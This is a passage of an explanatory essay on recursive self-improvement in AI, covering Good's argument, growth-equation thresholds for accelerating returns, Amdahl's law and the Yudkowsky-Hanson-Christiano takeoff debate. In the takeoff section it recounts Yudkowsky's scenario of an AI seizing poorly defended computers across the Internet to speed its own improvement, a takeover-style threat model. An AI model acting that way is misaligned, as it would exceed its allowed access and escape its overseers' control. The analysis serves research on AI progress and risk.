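# Recursive self-improvement in AI: whether it would appear gradually, and what would show that its returns do not diminish

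## What recursive self-improvement means and how the loop works

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help with the next round. People discussed it for decades as a thought experiment, but it is now part of the daily work of the companies that build the most capable models. At Anthropic, for example, the language model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, according to the company's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Nobody has settled what this loop does over time. It might raise the pace of progress once and leave it at the new level. Or each round might make the next one come faster, even without more researchers or chips. Economists who study the question call this second possibility self-sustaining acceleration.

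### Good's argument

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded directly from this that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks prescient now, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones.

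Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong, because even if each machine can design a better one, an endless run of improvements can add up to very little. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined the argument premise by premise and identified the assumption it depends on, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought this was the most promising premise for an opponent to challenge. If a 10 percent gain in one generation leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. If every generation instead gains the full 10 percent, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, though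 finding a scale on which "a hundred times as intelligent" means something is a separate problem.

So Good assumed the point in dispute. Hall, writing about self-improving programs, identified a gap even earlier in the argument. Even if people could build a machine that is their equal, and that machine could build another equal, it would not follow that either can improve without limit.

Even if a system gains 10 percent every generation, how fast it improves depends on how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take about half a century at a year each, but less than a year at a week each. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and argues that people who model these explosions have neglected it.

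### Three senses of one term

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly with coining it in 2001, though the idea is older. People first pictured a program that rewrites its own code and so becomes better at rewriting it. A LessWrong wiki entry from that tradition, *recursive self improvement*, distinguishes an agent that repeatedly improves itself from one that improves its ability to improve. The entry predicted that this would be harder for neural networks than for programs designed for the purpose. The loop that exists today runs on neural networks, which mostly help people build other neural networks rather than rewrite themselves.

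Usage has since spread in at least three directions. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, went through who means what:

- Any feedback from AI to AI research counts. METR lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk here. Ord also uses the term this way, deliberately, so that it covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.
- Only full automation counts, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Favaro and Clark write this way in the Anthropic essay.
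- Only feedback strong enough to speed up its own growth counts, so that progress outruns an exponential. METR gives Lambert as the example.

Because of these differences, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In early May 2026 Anthropic announced a research agenda and wrote that it saw signs of AI speeding up AI research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this as early signs of recursive self-improvement. A month later Anthropic's own essay reserved the term for full automation and stated, "We are not there yet." Anthropic's research had not regressed in between. A reader of the Axios article and a reader of the essay could both accept that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and that people still choose which problems to work on, yet the first would say that recursive self-improvement has begun and the second would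 say that it has not. OpenAI, in a line quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, sided with "early signs". Someone who uses the acceleration sense could not settle the question from either text, because the answer depends on how strongly each model speeds up work on the next, which the share of code written by AI does not measure.

Observers disagree about the role of AI tools in research, not only about what to call it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some observers see these tools as the early stage of Good's feedback loop. Others compare them to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. The spreadsheet comparison fits the wide sense of the term because, as Cunningham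 and colleagues remark, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement in some way. Engineers use computers to design computers, for example. The strength of the feedback would set AI apart, so the wide sense is a useful starting point but not a sufficient definition.

### Why full automation does not settle it

Cunningham and colleagues use models to show why the explosion need not start on the day AI does all of AI research, though they note that some writers treat that day as the start.

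Suppose a laboratory has no human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Each time its AI researchers double the efficiency of their own algorithms, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But ideas also get harder to find, so suppose each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the second takes three years' worth of work at twice the speed, or eighteen months, and the third takes twenty-seven months. Progress slows even though the laboratory is fully automated. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times the work of the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Progress speeds up in this case because the research gets harder more slowly, not because the laboratory is more automated. In this simple example, the threshold between slowing and accelerating is where each doubling takes exactly twice the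 work of the last.

Acceleration does not require full automation. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as human labour. A fixed staff of a hundred people would therefore be enough if each new model raised their output enough to outpace the rising difficulty of the problems. Anthropic similarly argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good judgement about what to research, because each person would direct far more work than before.

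That argument is limited by what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process nobody has sped up cap the speed of the whole. If people must do 5 percent of the work, and the rest has to wait while they do it, then infinitely fast AI on the other 95 percent makes the whole process at most twenty times as fast. Anthropic has already met a mild case of this, since human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. To accelerate beyond such a cap, a laboratory has to keep shrinking the human share. Still, a twentyfold speedup would be an enormous change, even if automation stopped there.

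Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, a company might keep its human researchers because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

### Once around the loop

An improvement at an AI laboratory might start with a researcher's idea for a different way to choose the examples a model trains on. Before anything runs, somebody has to turn the idea into a hypothesis, design an experiment that could tell whether it works, and decide whether it deserves scarce computing time more than the other ideas in the queue. Toner and colleagues class these as research scientists' tasks. An engineer, or increasingly an AI agent under an engineer's direction, then writes the code and fixes the bugs.

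The experiment is typically a training run smaller than the final model's, or a series of such runs. Someone watches for crashes and then interprets the result, which may well be ambiguous. Ideas that survive go into the recipe for the next large model, along with new data. AI contributes here too. At the 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading company described how internal AI tools had helped generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. AI models also filter huge amounts of training data and grade huge numbers of other models' answers.

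Next the company trains the large model and tests it. Staff often start using it for their own research before its public release. They may then finish the next experiment faster, or give the model a task that the old one could not do, which completes the loop.

The gain can come back as better AI researchers or as more of them. A more efficient algorithm, for example, may let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. Ord points out that much of the recent mathematics describes this second form, so it is a theory of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and strictly speaking does not model Good's intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

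Five inputs feed the loop. The estimates in the table are ones that Cunningham and colleagues gathered from several research groups and companies.

| Input | Its part in the loop | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Choose problems, judge results, do what AI cannot yet do | Total staff at leading companies grew about two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025 |
| Compute for experiments | Trial runs that show which ideas work | About 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024; final training runs used the other 10 |
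| Compute for running AI researchers | Powers the AI agents that write code and run experiments | No public figures for its share of research spending; OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding's share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months |
| Training compute | Turns the recipe into a finished model | Grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 |
| Data | The material the model learns from | Hardly any public estimates of spending |

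The first three inputs, together with the models themselves, produce better algorithms. Training compute and data then turn those algorithms into a more capable model. Whether the loop continues depends largely on how far one input can substitute for another. For example, a thousand extra AI researchers could keep it going despite a shortage of experiments if more thinking could make up for the shortage. Otherwise, they would have to wait for chips to run more experiments.

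In a slower loop, better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This can also accelerate AI progress, but that progress then depends on the wider economy as well as on research.

### What the measures capture

To tell whether the loop is speeding up, researchers need to measure its output. They rely on four quantities, each of which is incomplete.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed falls to a third, efficiency has tripled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, by 2026 better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5 a year. That figure covers only text prediction, so it misses other improvements people want, such as those from training after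 the text-prediction stage. The gain may also depend on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that puts it at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. The measure also does not apply when the old method could not have reached the new capability with any amount of compute.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains with four times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. This measure assumes that compute and efficiency are interchangeable, which the size effect casts doubt on, and it leaves out data.

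A capability index tries to measure the models directly. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks by fitting a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty, so systems can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. An index can only reflect what its benchmarks test. It could rise because models have become very good at problems with checkable answers, even if their judgement about which problems to work on, which is harder to test, barely improves.

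How steady progress looks also depends on the units used to measure capability. If the index rises by the same number of points every year, progress is linear on the index itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the exponential of the index, so on their measure the same history is exponential growth. Chalmers noted the general problem in 2010. If Good's argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The strength of the whole loop does not depend on the choice of units, because capability enters the calculation twice, once as the product of better algorithms and once as a help in finding the next ones, and the units cancel.

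METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For Claude Opus 3, in March 2024, that was about four minutes, according to Anthropic. The model itself may finish much sooner or take longer. A 50 percent success rate is low for work that nobody checks, though Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80 percent reliability. The tasks are largely software tasks, so a twelve-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person twelve hours. The measure is also limited by the supply of long tasks. METR described one 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, as being at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

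Both kinds of capability measure depend on the resources the tester gives the model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising an AI agent's compute limit in a test changes both its measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

A rise in either measure also does not show what caused it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. A company could buy that much compute, train with its existing algorithms, and gain those points without any contribution from an AI researcher.

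## The condition for returns that do not diminish

The threshold in the earlier example, where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice the work of the last, assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, which rarely happens in research. Economists have an equation that does not make this assumption, and a few lines of algebra turn it into a threshold for AI.

### The Jones equation

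The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation to repair a theory of economic growth. Earlier models implied that an economy doing more research would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies did not bear this out. For AI research, let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. Then

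$$\text{rate of improvement} = \delta \, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, they duplicate nothing, and twice as many researchers improve the algorithms twice as fast. In practice, two teams may unknowingly run the same experiment or spend time coordinating to avoid doing so, so λ may be below 1. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to go twice as fast.

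The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Nobody can make either discovery again. The effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

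$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta \, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If β is 0.5, a laboratory that has quadrupled its efficiency improves it at half the earlier percentage rate with the same staff. If β were zero, the same staff could maintain the earlier rate forever.

When all the researchers are human, steady growth requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, each doubling of the workforce supports 0.8 doublings of efficiency. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call this ratio, λ/β, the returns to research effort, or r. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, defines r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The two definitions agree when the workforce grows exponentially, because cumulative research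 then grows at the same percentage rate as the workforce.

With human researchers, a high r means that progress takes less research effort, but it can't make progress accelerate on its own. If the workforce stops growing, A^(−β) lowers the growth rate, however slowly. Jones therefore concluded that long-run growth depends on factors usually taken as given, such as population growth.

### Replacing people with AI

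AI changes this because research now produces researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a stock of compute C. If efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many of them, so L = C × A. According to Ord, the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999, made much the same move when they modelled AI labour speeding up the improvement of chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

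$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta \, (CA)^{\lambda} A^{-\beta} = \delta \, C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With C fixed, only the last factor can change. It rises with A exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than one. Every gain in efficiency adds AI researchers, which raises the growth rate by an amount that depends on λ. It also uses up an idea that nobody can find again, which lowers the growth rate by an amount that depends on β. If r is exactly one, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If r is below one, each round of progress, in Tadepalli's phrase, "buys less than the next round costs", and the growth rate falls.

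Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A in the rate of improvement, 1 + λ − β, whereas here r means λ/β. Both quantities pass one at the same point, so they give the same answer about whether a loop accelerates, but their values can differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

The step L = CA also uses training efficiency in place of running efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency measures the compute it takes to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute it takes to run one. Tadepalli relies mainly on running costs for this reason. Forethought expects the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates, in which case the substitution makes little difference. But if each doubling of training efficiency brought only half a doubling of running efficiency, AI labour would grow only as the square root of A, and r would have to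 exceed two.

### Three laboratories

Suppose three automated laboratories have the same fixed compute and face the same problems, and β is 0.5 in each. Each takes six months to double efficiency for the first time. They differ only in how well their AI researchers avoid duplicating work.

At each point in a doubling, A is twice what it was at the corresponding point in the previous doubling, so the growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times as high. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The table also includes a laboratory with a fixed human staff for comparison.

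| Laboratory | r | Each doubling takes | First three doublings (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, λ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.933 times as long as the last | 6.0, 5.6, 5.2 | 3.2 | 45 months |
| AI researchers, λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | As long as the last | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 6.0 | 60 months |
| AI researchers, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.072 times as long as the last | 6.0, 6.4, 6.9 | 11.2 | 84 months |
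| Fixed human staff | – | 1.414 times as long as the last | 6.0, 8.5, 12.0 | 136 | About 37 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in every row, so each improvement is harder than the last in the laboratory that accelerates, just as it is for the human staff. Evidence of diminishing returns in AI research therefore shows only that β is greater than zero, which is true of almost any field. To show that the loop will fade, one would have to show that β is greater than λ. "Returns that do not diminish" has to mean returns to the whole loop, including the extra researchers that each improvement makes possible.

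A loop that is slowing down can still be fast, because whether r is above or below one determines only whether the pace rises or falls. The laboratory with λ at 0.4 becomes a thousand times more efficient in seven years, while the human laboratory takes 37. Forethought describes a more dramatic case in which r is 0.7, but software is already doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

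Those figures lengthen much faster than the ones in the table because they leave out duplication, which amounts to setting λ to 1. r alone determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, but how quickly they do so depends on the gap between λ and β. With r at 0.8, for example, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last if λ is 0.4, but 19 percent longer if λ is 1. Turning a published estimate of r into a timetable therefore requires some idea of λ, and most of the published estimates, which fall on both sides of 1, are of r alone.

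Taken literally, the accelerating row of the table implies infinite efficiency after about 90 months, because its doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. Cunningham and his co-authors use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of growth to infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen. The usual view is that such a curve could fit a real process well for a while, as an exponential fits the start of an epidemic, until some limit missing from the equation slows the growth.

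Growth can keep accelerating without efficiency becoming infinite at a finite date. The equation produces that infinity because it raises A to a fixed power. If the rate of improvement were instead proportional to A times the logarithm of A, the growth rate would rise forever but efficiency would remain finite at every date. Ord thinks this intermediate kind of growth is more plausible than it looks, mainly because a real loop's generation time cannot shrink to zero.

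### Adding up the paths

The Jones equation describes one simple laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule that also covers more complicated ones. Their rule uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. The exponents in the Jones equation are elasticities. For example, one percent more research labour speeds up improvement by λ percent.

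To test whether returns diminish, we can draw an arrow from each quantity to whatever it helps to produce and label the arrow with the elasticity. We then multiply the elasticities along each path that leads from efficiency (A) back to the rate at which A improves, and add up the products. Returns do not diminish if the sum is at least one, because when A is one percent higher, its rate of improvement must also be at least one percent higher to keep the percentage pace from falling.

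The automated laboratory with λ at 0.6 has two such paths. One is direct, since new algorithms build on old ones, and its elasticity is 1 − β, or 0.5. The other goes through labour. One percent more efficiency means one percent more AI researchers, who speed up improvement by 0.6 percent. The sum is 1.1, so the laboratory accelerates. (This sum is the exponent that Ord calls r.)

Now suppose people still do some of the work, and that a unit of human labour and a unit of AI labour are interchangeable. If AI supplies a share s of the total, one percent more AI researchers is only s percent more labour, and the path through labour shrinks to s × λ. Subtracting the direct path from both sides of the condition and dividing by β leaves

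$$r \times s > 1$$

If r is 1.2, the loop starts to accelerate once AI does five sixths of the research, so the last stretch before full automation is important. AI's share of the research, s, tends to rise as AI gets more efficient, so a laboratory could start below the threshold and cross it without any change in λ or β.

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into the same form, with r multiplied by the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by one percent. That percentage could exceed one, because better algorithms might make AI researchers more able as well as more numerous. If a one percent gain in efficiency raised effective research effort by 1.5 percent, an r of 0.8 would be enough, because 0.8 × 1.5 is 1.2, which is above one. Requiring r itself to exceed one is therefore the right test for a laboratory that only gets more copies of the same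 AI researcher, but it is too strict if the copies also get better.

It may be too lenient in another respect. Counting all research labour on a single scale implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, and it is equally hard to believe that enough copies of a mediocre AI model would do better research than he does.

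Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must exceed one because the lower one determines the long-run course. If only efficiency improves fast enough, more and more AI workers wait for people to finish the tasks AI cannot do. If only capability improves fast enough, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

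Suppose λ stays at 0.6 and β at 0.5, and tasks are moderately complementary (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, at the low end of what models of AI-driven growth usually assume). For returns not to diminish in Tadepalli's model, AI must then take over at least a quarter of the remaining human-only work with each doubling of efficiency. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, the figure is 44 percent. The human share never reaches zero in this model. It only has to shrink fast enough that progress does not reach the cap set by Amdahl's law.

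The analysis so far has held chips fixed. If better AI also leads to more chips and data, several quantities accumulate at once, and adding up paths is no longer enough. One has to tabulate how strongly each quantity speeds up the growth of every other, then check whether the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds one.

Two loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together. Suppose the algorithm loop alone has a strength of 0.9 and the chip loop alone 0.5. Suppose also that one percent more chips speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.3 percent, and one percent more algorithmic efficiency speeds up chip purchases by 0.2 percent. The loops fall short of one by 0.1 and 0.5, and multiplying these shortfalls gives 0.05. Multiplying the effects the loops have on each other, 0.3 and 0.2, gives 0.06. The combined system accelerates because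 0.06 is larger than 0.05.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the whole economy, where advances in one research field help others and higher output funds more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Any singularity in these models marks the point where the model must fail, so the six-year figure is better read as a sign of how strongly the loops reinforce one another than as a forecast. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration at roughly 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. An r below one would therefore rule out a runaway in software alone,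 but not a slower one that includes factories.

The condition also depends on what is supposed to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into algorithmic progress. Algorithms might accelerate while broad capabilities slow down, if each gain in efficiency does less for broad capabilities than the last. For broad capabilities to accelerate, the sum of the paths must exceed one after adding a term for this change. If the paths sum to 1.1, but every one percent gain in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.2 percent, the total is 0.9. Customers would then see progress slow down even while researchers in the laboratory saw their algorithms improve ever faster.

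### What "robust" adds

This arithmetic applies only to one moment. The elasticities can change as AI improves, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that meeting the condition once does not mean meeting it forever. For returns to be robust, the condition has to keep holding through a long stretch of progress, after the easy ideas have been found and AI has taken over the tasks that suit it best. An acceleration in AI progress is weak evidence of this, because at least three different processes can cause one.

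The least dramatic case is a one-off speed-up, in which the rate of progress rises to a new level and then stops rising. If every researcher gets a tool that doubles their output but never improves, and λ is 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 1.5 times as fast. But researchers also reach the harder problems sooner, and if the workforce keeps growing only as fast as it did before, the pace gradually falls back to its original level. The laboratory stays ahead of where it would have been without the tool, but the gap stops widening.

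Even if r is below one, a feedback loop can cause a longer-lasting one-off speed-up, provided that people keep adding chips. Take λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5 again. If the number of human researchers doubles every year, efficiency doubles 0.8 times a year. If AI does the research instead and compute doubles every year, the pace settles at four doublings a year, five times as fast. In general the multiple is 1/(1 − r), so it becomes very large as r approaches one. The acceleration would be large and mostly the work of AI, but progress would begin to slow if chip deliveries stopped growing, as in the λ = 0.4 row of the table.

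In a growth spurt, the loop does exceed the threshold, but only for a time, usually because the part of the work that AI speeds up stops being the part that matters. Suppose λ exceeds β by 0.1 today, as in the accelerating laboratory, and this margin shrinks by 0.02 with every doubling of efficiency. The margin reaches zero after five doublings. By then the growth rate has risen by only 19 percent, and after another five doublings it is back to its starting value. A measurement at the outset would correctly have put this laboratory above the threshold.

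Self-sustaining acceleration needs no growth in outside inputs. To exclude temporary rises, Tadepalli also requires the growth rate to keep increasing by at least some fixed proportion for each percent of further progress, however far progress has gone. The laboratory with a constant λ of 0.6 meets this definition, but the laboratory whose margin shrinks does not.

No real laboratory could pass a test that requires returns never to diminish. Forethought notes that r must eventually fall to zero, since a fixed amount of hardware can presumably support only so much capability, and at that limit more research achieves nothing. It also sees no good reason why the limit should lie just above the level of human researchers. Strictly speaking, every software loop that accelerates is therefore a growth spurt, and its practical importance depends on how many doublings it lasts and how far λ exceeds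 β during them. If λ exceeds β by a modest 0.1, five doublings of algorithmic efficiency raise the pace of progress by about 40 percent. Twenty doublings, which make the algorithms about a million times as efficient, raise it fourfold. If λ exceeds β by 0.5, twenty doublings raise it about a thousandfold.

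## Whether the loop would start gradually or at a threshold

An AI laboratory could cross the threshold described in the previous section suddenly or gradually. People who argue about which is more likely often merge three questions: whether progress jumps to a higher speed or passes through every speed in between, how long the whole process takes, and whether anyone outside the laboratory could see it. For example, a loop could speed up smoothly and still go from weak to overwhelming in three weeks. A company could also make a sudden breakthrough and keep it secret for a year.

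The term "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion. A "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised "slow takeoff" for a smooth one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that "slow" normally means taking a long time, whereas a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner. Suppose human researchers alone would need ten years to build superhuman AI. If AI is useless to them until the last day, they need the full ten. If AI doubles their pace from the halfway point, they finish in seven and a half. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, objects that this comparison assumes the same amount of work in both cases. Someone who expects a jump may also believe that superhuman AI takes less work to reach.

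### Flatline or explosion

The best-known argument for a sudden start is in Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Yudkowsky argued that feedback changes the kind of growth, as when a bondholder spends the interest on more bonds. Until now, he said, the improver has stayed roughly constant. Natural selection improved brains, and brains that hardly changed then improved technology. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms also changes the improver, so he concluded that the smooth curves of the past are a poor guide.

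Yudkowsky then claimed that a system with this feedback should either soon stop improving or improve explosively ("go FOOM"). Anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought a real system was unlikely to meet.

Yudkowsky also expected progress to be uneven. An AI whose current plans for improving itself would take fifty years might seize poorly defended computers across the Internet, or rent more computing power. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, that would be a large jump. An AI might also come to understand AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject, and he expected the real explosion at that point. He cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees, who share about 95 percent of their DNA, as slight evidence that such thresholds exist.

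The keyhole claim is the easiest to test, because in the Jones equation the keyhole is the case where r is exactly one. Yudkowsky is right that, strictly, only that exact value qualifies, but a loop with r slightly above or below one behaves much the same way for a long time. Take the automated laboratory from the previous section, with β at 0.5 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes six months. Ten doublings take about fifteen years if its AI researchers duplicate a great deal of work (λ = 0.2), and about twenty months if they duplicate none (λ = 1). Nearly the whole plausible range of λ therefore leads to a thousandfold improvement on a human timescale.

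Yudkowsky had a faster process in mind, one that takes weeks or hours, in a line that Steve Newman quotes in Am I Stronger Yet?'s *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. The laboratory with no duplication eventually reaches that speed. If the equation is taken literally, all the doublings after the tenth take about three weeks in total. So the argument works better as a claim about how such a process ends, if nothing limits it, than about how it begins.

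Readers raised a similar objection in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*. One pointed out that the rate in the equation for compound growth can take any value, and that nothing in the mathematics separates fast from slow. Another, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff of six months while denying that anyone could predict its course quantitatively. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers can estimate how small a region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where it will go. He argued that most possible speeds are far too slow or far too fast for people to follow, so an AI would probably miss the human range. Phil replied that people do all the early work on the AI, which ties it to the human timescale at the start. That seems correct, because the loop's starting speed depends on laboratories staffed by people and isn't drawn at random from all possible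 speeds.

The argument from sudden resources is weak for a different reason: in the Jones equation, extra chips make every step faster without changing r. They could push a loop over the threshold only if they also changed how the loop works, for example by letting AI take over a larger share of the research. Yudkowsky compared the AI to a pile of uranium, but uranium can go from a fading chain reaction to a growing one when someone adds more of the same material.

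### What Hanson and Christiano deny

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the first premise in a long blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008 about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or longer, and each invention would help with the next, as gears led to steam engines and then to railways. Technology has always fed back on itself in this way, so Hanson saw no reason to think self-improvement inside one AI would break with earlier growth.

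Hanson described human history as a series of periods of exponential growth, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. Another such period would fit the pattern, and he did not expect growth to stay at its present rate. But he rejected the idea of a fast *local* explosion, in which one system leaves the rest of the world behind. So far the loop looks closer to his view, because it runs through thousands of employees, several rival companies and their chip suppliers. It could become more local if a single company's AI systems came to do most of the useful research.

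Christiano accepted that AI could eventually improve itself very quickly, but in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* he argued that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that is great at it. People would already be using the mediocre system, so the great one would arrive in a world that AI had already changed. If a project that could take over the world were about to become affordable, he reasoned, somebody would have had good reason to spend half as much on a weaker system six months earlier and profit from it.

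Christiano also rejected the lesson from chimpanzees. He argued that evolution did not select for the ability to build power stations, so that ability could appear suddenly. Developers do try to make AI useful, and qualities that people deliberately optimise tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to a brain that evolved for life as an ape still produced one that could also do nuclear physics, and that AI developers might run into a similar change.

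He was willing to grant that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that it would have almost as much effect. He noted that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An almost-critical reactor did precede the first critical one, but only by about an hour. He argued that a chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 1.001 behaves enormously differently from one with a factor of 0.999, although the factor itself has barely changed.

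The reactor example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. A small fraction of the neutrons in a reactor appear seconds after the fission that causes them, so at a factor of 1.001 the power grows over tens of seconds rather than a fraction of a second. Operators rely on this delay to keep control. How abrupt a threshold seems depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes, as well as on which side of the threshold the system is.

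Evidence from AI research now supports Christiano's claim about forerunners. Newman's essay, written around 2023, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on machine-learning researchers who were already giving simple tasks to language models. One of them put off coding work for six hours because ChatGPT was down. Systems that are mediocre at AI research have therefore been in use for more than three years. A jump could still come later, for instance when AI becomes good at choosing research directions.

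Christiano's own test was economic: he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far above any rate so far. Yudkowsky was happy to bet the other way, partly because regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI from showing up in economic statistics. Both could be right about different quantities if AI research speeds up gradually while the economy hardly responds until late.

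### How gradual automation can end steeply

Even if AI takes over research at a perfectly steady rate, the pace of research can rise very unevenly. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *f* of a project instant and people still do the rest at their old pace, one task after another, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

The project runs twice as fast at 50 percent automation, ten times as fast at 90 percent and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Going from zero to 50 percent adds 1 times the original speed, slightly less than the 1.1 times added by going from 90 to 91 percent.

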